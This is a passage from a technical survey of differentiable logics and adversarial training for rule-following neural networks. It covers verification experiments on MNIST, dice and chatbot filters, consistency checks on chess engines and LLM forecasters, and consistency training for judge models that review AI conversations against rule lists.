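Every logic in the table lacks at least one property. The minimum lacks shadow-lifting. DL2 lacks idempotence, so writing a condition twice doubles its loss. STL lacks associativity, so nesting conditions changes the result and a user has to combine them all in one operation. QLL also lacks idempotence, but repeating a condition changes the result by only $(\log 2)/p$, which is 0.14 at a hardness of 5. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, checked many of these properties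 with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also show that STL's operation becomes associative as its parameter goes to infinity, but it then becomes the minimum and loses shadow-lifting.

### "For all" as a maximum or an average

A statement about all inputs is like an "and" with infinitely many conditions, so it raises the same choice. DL2 translates "for all" into a maximum, which the adversary approximates. Flinkow and colleagues (2023) also mention an approach that translates it into an expectation, an average over a probability distribution of inputs. Like the average-case penalty, this can hide rare, severe violations.

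Signed losses make this worse, because satisfied inputs can cancel violations. If a rule holds by 0.1 on 90% of inputs and fails by 0.5 on the rest, the average loss is −0.04, which wrongly suggests that the rule holds. DL2 avoids this because its losses are never negative.

Capucci and colleagues point out that the usual training objective contains both readings. It takes a maximum over the region around each training example and an expectation over the examples. They propose, as future work, a "for all" with adjustable hardness. In QLL's terms, one such formula for a loss $\ell$ is

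$$\tfrac{1}{p}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{p\ell}\big]$$

In the earlier example, one instance in 10,000 violates a rule by 0.9, and the plain average is 0.00009. This formula gives 0.0018 at $p = 5$, 0.44 at $p = 20$, and approaches 0.9 as $p$ grows. Like van Krieken and colleagues' averages, it detects the violation only if the violating instance is in the sample.

### The 2026 comparison

In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks with seven logics, and also without a rule, then compared the results of gradient searches with formal proofs. They used MNIST, FASHION and a new set of 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. The constraints were:

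- Classification robustness (MNIST and FASHION): the correct label keeps the highest score when no pixel changes by more than 0.2.
- Strong classification robustness (MNIST and FASHION): the correct label's logit stays above a threshold, 0.7 on MNIST and 0.6 on FASHION.
- Clothing and footwear (FASHION, changes up to 0.1): for an item of clothing, the correct label outscores all footwear labels, and the reverse for footwear.
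- Dice (changes up to 4/255): "not both" forbids predicting two opposite faces of a die, and "exactly one" also requires one face from each opposite pair.

Flinkow and colleagues searched for violations with AutoPGD, using 20 steps and two restarts on MNIST and FASHION, and 30 steps and three restarts on the dice data. Each network had two small convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 channels, and trained for 100 passes through the data. They did not tune for individual logics, and they averaged results over five random seeds.

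They used the verifier Marabou for the proofs, calling it through Vehicle, a language for specifying the behaviour of neural networks. A user writes a rule once in Vehicle, which can translate it into a training loss, queries for a verifier and code for a theorem prover. Marabou ran on a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. Verification took almost nine days in total, compared with less than four for training.

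They measured constraint security with two attacks, one that maximized the loss of the logic used to train the network and one that always maximized QLL's loss. The table shows classification robustness on MNIST, in percent.

| Logic | Prediction accuracy | Random points | Security: own attack | Security: QLL attack | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
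| Gödel | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

The fuzzy logics show how misleading constraint security can be. The Gödel network's constraint security was 94.7% under its own attack but 0.3% under QLL's. Its own attack found hardly more violations than random points did, so the search during training must have been little better than random sampling. The trained network was about as fragile as one trained without the rule. This is the closest these experiments come to testing training without a working search, although the flat loss may also have weakened the weight updates.

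QLL's advantage is large but uncertain in size. Its 46.0% has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and DL2's 10.4% has one of 21.6. Marabou also ran out of time on 30.0% of the cases for QLL and 26.4% for DL2. Together, the proofs and the QLL attack put the true share of robust images at roughly 46% to 68% for QLL and 10% to 23% for DL2, so QLL is ahead anywhere in these ranges. At half the permitted pixel change, Marabou verified 88.2% of cases for QLL and 38.6% for DL2. On FASHION, it verified 23.2% for QLL and none for the other logics.

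The second table covers the other constraints. Each logic's entry lists the percentages for security under that logic's own attack, security under the QLL attack, and verified satisfaction. The STL parameter and the QLL hardness are both 5.

| Constraint | No rule: verified | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong robustness, MNIST | 2.0 | 100.0 → 62.7 → 24.2 | 100.0 → 100.0 → 93.4 | 100.0 → 100.0 → 93.4 |
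| Strong robustness, FASHION | 0.0 | 100.0 → 39.4 → 15.2 | 100.0 → 100.0 → 99.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 → 99.0 |
| Clothing and footwear | 19.0 | 99.8 → 61.8 → 31.0 | 99.8 → 56.2 → 25.8 | 99.0 → 99.0 → 87.2 |
| Dice: not both | 12.4 | 95.9 → 65.0 → 13.5 | 97.1 → 97.4 → 73.5 | 95.6 → 95.3 → 69.7 |
| Dice: exactly one | 6.2 | 90.0 → 34.1 → 3.2 | 41.8 → 44.7 → 10.6 | 51.5 → 49.7 → 14.7 |

Security exceeds verified satisfaction in every case, and the gap is usually smallest for the networks trained with QLL. STL equals QLL on strong robustness and is slightly ahead on "not both", although Flinkow and colleagues write that QLL consistently outperforms the other logics. QLL's clearest advantage is on clothing and footwear, where a hardness of 1 did even better, at 97.4%. Prediction accuracy there was 2 to 3 points lower than when training without the rule.

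The near-perfect scores for strong robustness don't necessarily show that the networks became more robust. The threshold applies to the raw logit, so a network can satisfy the constraint by raising all ten logits by the same constant, which changes neither its probabilities nor its data loss. STL and QLL have identical scores because they translate a single comparison in the same way and the constraint contains no "and" or "or". Their loss keeps falling as the logit rises further above the threshold, while DL2's stops at zero. The extra margin probably explains much of the difference in verified results.

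For the "not both" rule, the networks trained with Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic match the network trained without the rule in prediction accuracy and in every verification figure, including the standard deviations, so the penalty seems to have had no effect. For Gödel logic, this is because its "not" turns 0 into 1 and every other value into 0, which leaves no useful gradient.

None of these constraints tests vacuous satisfaction. Their "if" parts depend on the correct label, which training can't change.

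### When a low loss implies that the rule holds

By DL2's theorem, the loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds. Capucci and colleagues object that the loss is never exactly zero in practice, and that the theorem doesn't explain why a smaller loss should mean the constraint is better satisfied. They replace the theorem with a result that covers every value of the loss.

Their proof system for QLL assigns a number to each proof, and a formula's provability is the highest number any of its proofs can reach. They prove that, at a given input, the provability of a specification from the network's outputs and the label equals $e^{-\text{loss}}$. A loss of 0.7 gives a provability of 0.50, a loss of 0 gives 1, and a loss of −0.7 gives 2.0. Lowering the loss therefore always increases the degree to which the specification follows from the network's outputs.

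That degree isn't the same as ordinary truth. Flinkow and colleagues prove that a formula is true in the ordinary sense exactly when its loss at infinite hardness is zero or less. Training uses a finite hardness, and there the two can disagree. Suppose both parts of an "or" fail by 0.1, so the formula is false. At a hardness of 5, its loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{5}\log\big(2e^{-0.5}\big) \approx -0.04$$

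This value is below zero, as if the formula were true. The soft loss of an "and" errs in the safe direction, because it is never below the larger of its parts' losses.

At a single input, the error for an "or" with $n$ parts is at most $(\log n)/p$, so with two parts and a hardness of $p = 5$, any loss below −0.14 guarantees that the formula holds. Flinkow and colleagues list as a limitation of their work the lack of a proven bound relating the loss at test time to satisfaction of the exact rule.

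Such a bound would still apply to one input at a time. Capucci and colleagues' theory covers "for all" only over finite sets, and they leave the search over a continuous region outside the logic, so proving that a rule holds across a whole region still requires a verifier.

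## Language since 2023: sentence regions and large models

Minervini and Riedel's 2018 adversary edited real sentences. The adversary in *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) instead follows gradients through a space of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from sentences. Most points in that space don't correspond to any sentence.

They built two filters that a chatbot might need. One recognizes when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and the other recognizes medical questions. Their datasets hold 6,800 and 2,917 queries, respectively. In both filters, a ready-made language model, Sentence-BERT, computes the embedding, and a small network with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons classifies it. They trained and verified only the small network.

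### Boxes around rewordings

The rule is that rewording a query must not change its label. Casadio and colleagues turn it into a region to search as follows:

1. Take a query, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", and make altered copies. Character edits add typos. Word edits drop, repeat or reorder words, or change the tense. A language model called Polyjuice rewrites whole sentences.
2. Compute the embeddings of the query and its copies.
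3. Rotate the space so that its axes follow the directions in which the embeddings vary most.
4. For each coordinate, take the lowest and the highest value among the embeddings. These limits define a box.

The rotation matters because the sides of a box are parallel to the axes. The smallest box containing the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) is a square with sides of length 2, but after a 45-degree rotation the points lie along an axis and the box shrinks to a line segment.

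Training runs PGD inside each box, with a separate step size for each coordinate, and teaches the network to assign the query's label to the worst point found. Flinkow and colleagues credit this work with making the first systematic case for training on boxes. Their 2025 framework extended the approach to controllers.

The verifier Marabou then tried to prove that the label stays the same throughout each box. The second row of the table is for training with the altered queries added to the data, without a search. The third row is for training with a search over cubes that extend 0.05 from each query in every direction, regardless of the rewordings. The boxes come from word edits for the robot questions and from Polyjuice for the medical ones. All figures are percentages.

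| Training | Robot questions: accuracy | Boxes proved | Medical questions: accuracy | Boxes proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.57 | 11.69 | 94.49 | 61.57 |
| Altered queries added | 94.59 | 11.30 | 93.19 | 38.22 |
| PGD in cubes | 92.24 | 41.93 | 95.04 | 66.22 |
| PGD in boxes | 92.37 | 45.12 | 93.49 | 82.24 |

Training with the search nearly quadrupled the number of proofs for robot questions. Training on the same edits without a search had no effect on those questions and lost 23 points on the medical ones. Few studies of adversarial regularization include anything this close to a control without a search. The match is inexact because the added copies are five or six fixed points per query, while the proofs cover everything between them.

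The plain cubes did almost as well as the boxes on the robot questions, so the search itself mattered more there than the shape of the region. But the boxes were 16 points ahead on the medical questions. The verifier checked the same boxes the network had trained on, so these percentages don't show how well the training carries over to new queries.

### Vectors without sentences

Very small regions are easy to verify but nearly useless, because they contain few rewordings of the original queries. Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 new rewordings of the robot questions and counted how many each kind of region contained. Cubes extending 0.005 from each query contained 1.95% of them, although a verifier could verify 88.67% of these cubes even for the ordinary network. Cubes extending 0.05 contained 38.47%, and the word-edit boxes contained 47.67%. One large box around all the robot questions,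 shrunk to exclude the other queries, contained 50.91%, but no attempt to verify it succeeded.

The new rewordings were edits of the same training queries, and some used the same kinds of edit that had shaped the boxes. The boxes therefore probably cover a smaller share of what new users type.

The boxes can also contain sentences that don't belong there. Casadio and colleagues asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If its embedding lies inside a verified box, the network is guaranteed to mislabel it, because the proof covers every vector in the box regardless of what the corresponding sentence means.

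Training on broader boxes also produces more false alarms. When Casadio and colleagues built the boxes from character edits, word edits and Vicuna's rewrites together, the filter caught 98.63% of the robot questions in the test set, up from 91.29%. But the share of flagged queries that really were robot questions fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. With embeddings from a larger model, that share fell from 96.74% to 60.18%. Casadio and colleagues accept the false alarms because wrongly withholding an answer is a nuisance, while failing to disclose that a chatbot is a machine may break the law.

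### Searching real inputs, but only to test

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, searched real inputs for broken rules. They tested models and did not train them on what they found. Their reason for using rules is that people can't check the individual decisions of a model that outperforms them, but can still notice when two decisions conflict. They covered three areas:

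- Chess: Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human, rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns must not change the rating, and neither must swapping the two sides' positions. Playing the only legal move, or the engine's own recommended move, should leave the rating about the same once it is adjusted for whose turn it is.
- Forecasting: GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 must give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1, and must give reworded questions the same probability. Their forecasts of a sprint record must never get slower in later years. Their conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule, $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$.
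- Law: rewording one fact of a human rights case must not change the verdict of a BERT classifier. If GPT-3.5-turbo denies a suspect bail, it must not grant bail to the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

For chess, Fluri and colleagues compared random sampling with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts from 1,000 random boards and scores each one by how much the engine's rating changes when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It keeps the highest-scoring boards, swaps pieces between them, makes small random changes and repeats this for up to 20 generations before starting over. Each method examined 50,000 boards. The table shows the share of boards on which the ratings differed by more than each threshold.

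| Difference above | Random boards | Guided search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9%, 8.8%, 8.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0%, 1.2%, 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09%, 0.2%, 0.08% |

The guided search found fewer small violations than random sampling but more large ones. Fluri and colleagues report a gain of up to ninefold, but that figure comes from the last row, where 0.01% is only about five boards. At a threshold of 0.5, the gain was between four- and tenfold.

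In the legal test, guidance meant choosing which fact to reword. Rewording a random fact changed the verdict only when the classifier was already close to undecided. Rewording the fact the classifier weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts and 7% of its "violation" verdicts. For the bail rule, Fluri and colleagues altered the records without a guided search, and GPT-3.5-turbo made a paradoxical decision for 78 of 1,560 suspects.

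The forecasting tests used no guided search either, but violations were still common. GPT-4 missed the negation rule by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of question pairs and Bayes' rule on 58.8% of question sets. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, as a simple substitute for training. Negation failures fell to 2.9%, but failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. Each increase is about five cases and may be chance, but there is no sign that reducing negation failures helped with the other rules.

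*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) continued this work with a benchmark whose questions resolve in 2028. An earlier version of the paper measures a model's inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. If a model gives both main US parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, the trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. This measure puts violations of different rules on one scale, which the inconsistency losses in earlier work did not do.

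### Training on sampled inconsistencies

No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to train a large language model on searched-for violations of logical rules. Existing methods train on sampled inconsistencies or on supplied rules and examples.

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes a question-answering model that answered that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. The survey includes a 2020 remedy for such inconsistency, which uses transitivity and symmetry to generate extra training questions and adds a consistency penalty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes LoCo-LMs, which train a model's beliefs to comply with given logical constraints, and REPAIR, which adds logically consistent comparisons to the training data.

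Other methods require only that a model behave the same when the wording changes. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains for this without labels. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) takes a clean and an altered version of the same prompt and penalizes differences in how the network processes them, for example in its attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others.

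The most detailed results come from *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026). A judge model reads a conversation and decides whether the AI in it broke any rule on a list. If the judge finds a violation when given one rule alone, it should also find one when given the whole list. Liao and colleagues tested six models on 500 conversations with 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's specification for its models. The verdict on the full list conflicted with the verdicts on individual rules in 40% to 80% of conversations, almost always because the judge was more lenient when given all the rules together.

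They then trained one of the judges, Gemma-4-31B, by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. The reward was the probability that the judge's verdict on the full list matched the original model's verdicts on the separate rules, combined. On conversations held out from training, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of the judge's verdicts on the full list but only 3.7% on single rules.

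The original model's verdicts stayed fixed as targets, so the judge couldn't earn the reward by labeling every conversation harmless. Many rule penalties can be satisfied in a similarly trivial way. The targets aren't necessarily correct, though. Liao and colleagues note that training the separate verdicts to match the verdict on the full list would be equally valid.

Liao and colleagues used an adversary to improve the rules instead of the model. In their RuleForge system, one language model searches for conversations on which a panel of judges disagrees, and another rewrites the list of rules to remove the ambiguity. This has the same min-max form as adversarial regularization, but it optimizes the text of the rules instead of the network's weights. The two best lists from ten runs made 17.8% and 21.4% of held-out conversations consistent, while about 4% became inconsistent. Both lists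 had gained explicit statements of which rules take priority.

### What stands in the way of a search

Text is still discrete, as it was in 2018, and prompts are longer. A prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, has about 10 million variants that differ in one token, and testing each one takes a lot of computation. To measure inconsistency on one conversation, Liao and colleagues needed one verdict on the full list and 57 separate verdicts. They made every call five times, which comes to about 145,000 calls for one model on 500 conversations. An adversary that tried 100 conversations for every training example, with one call per verdict, would make 5,800 calls per example. The answers are also long. The trained judge writes about 2,200 tokens of reasoning for a verdict on the full list.

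The search also needs a reliable way to score violations. Comparing probabilities is enough for yes-or-no answers, but long answers can contradict each other in ways that only a reader would notice. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models sets of contradictory statements about the positions of objects. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15% of cases, while o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, detected it in 98.95%. Reasoning models can therefore judge short statements well, but they add computation to each attempt.

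Longer material is still difficult even for recent models. In one of Liao and colleagues' examples, an AI tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, it judged that this response broke the rule, but when given all 57 rules, it found no violation. An adversary that maximized such a judge's score could end up finding the judge's mistakes instead of the model's contradictions.

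### Searching inside the model

Searching over a language model's internal vectors avoids trying prompts one by one. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) introduces Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, which adds a perturbation to the vectors the model computes from a question. The inner loop keeps the model fixed and makes the perturbation as large as possible, subject to a condition meant to preserve the question's meaning. PGD can't enforce this condition, so the method gives it an adjustable weight and alternates between updating the weight and updating the perturbation. The outer loop holds the perturbation fixed and trains the model on the usual text-prediction loss with the perturbation added.

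This adversary searches for distant rewordings of one question, not for violations of logical rules. A similar loop could search for violations of transitivity by perturbing the three sparrow questions to maximize the inconsistency loss on the probability of "yes". By the $K + 1$ rule, training with a ten-step search would take about 11 times as much computation as training on the same questions without a search. That is far less than ranking thousands of edited prompts takes, but the method works only for answers short enough to score in a single pass. As with the boxes around sentence embeddings, the worst point the search finds may not correspond to any question that someone could type.
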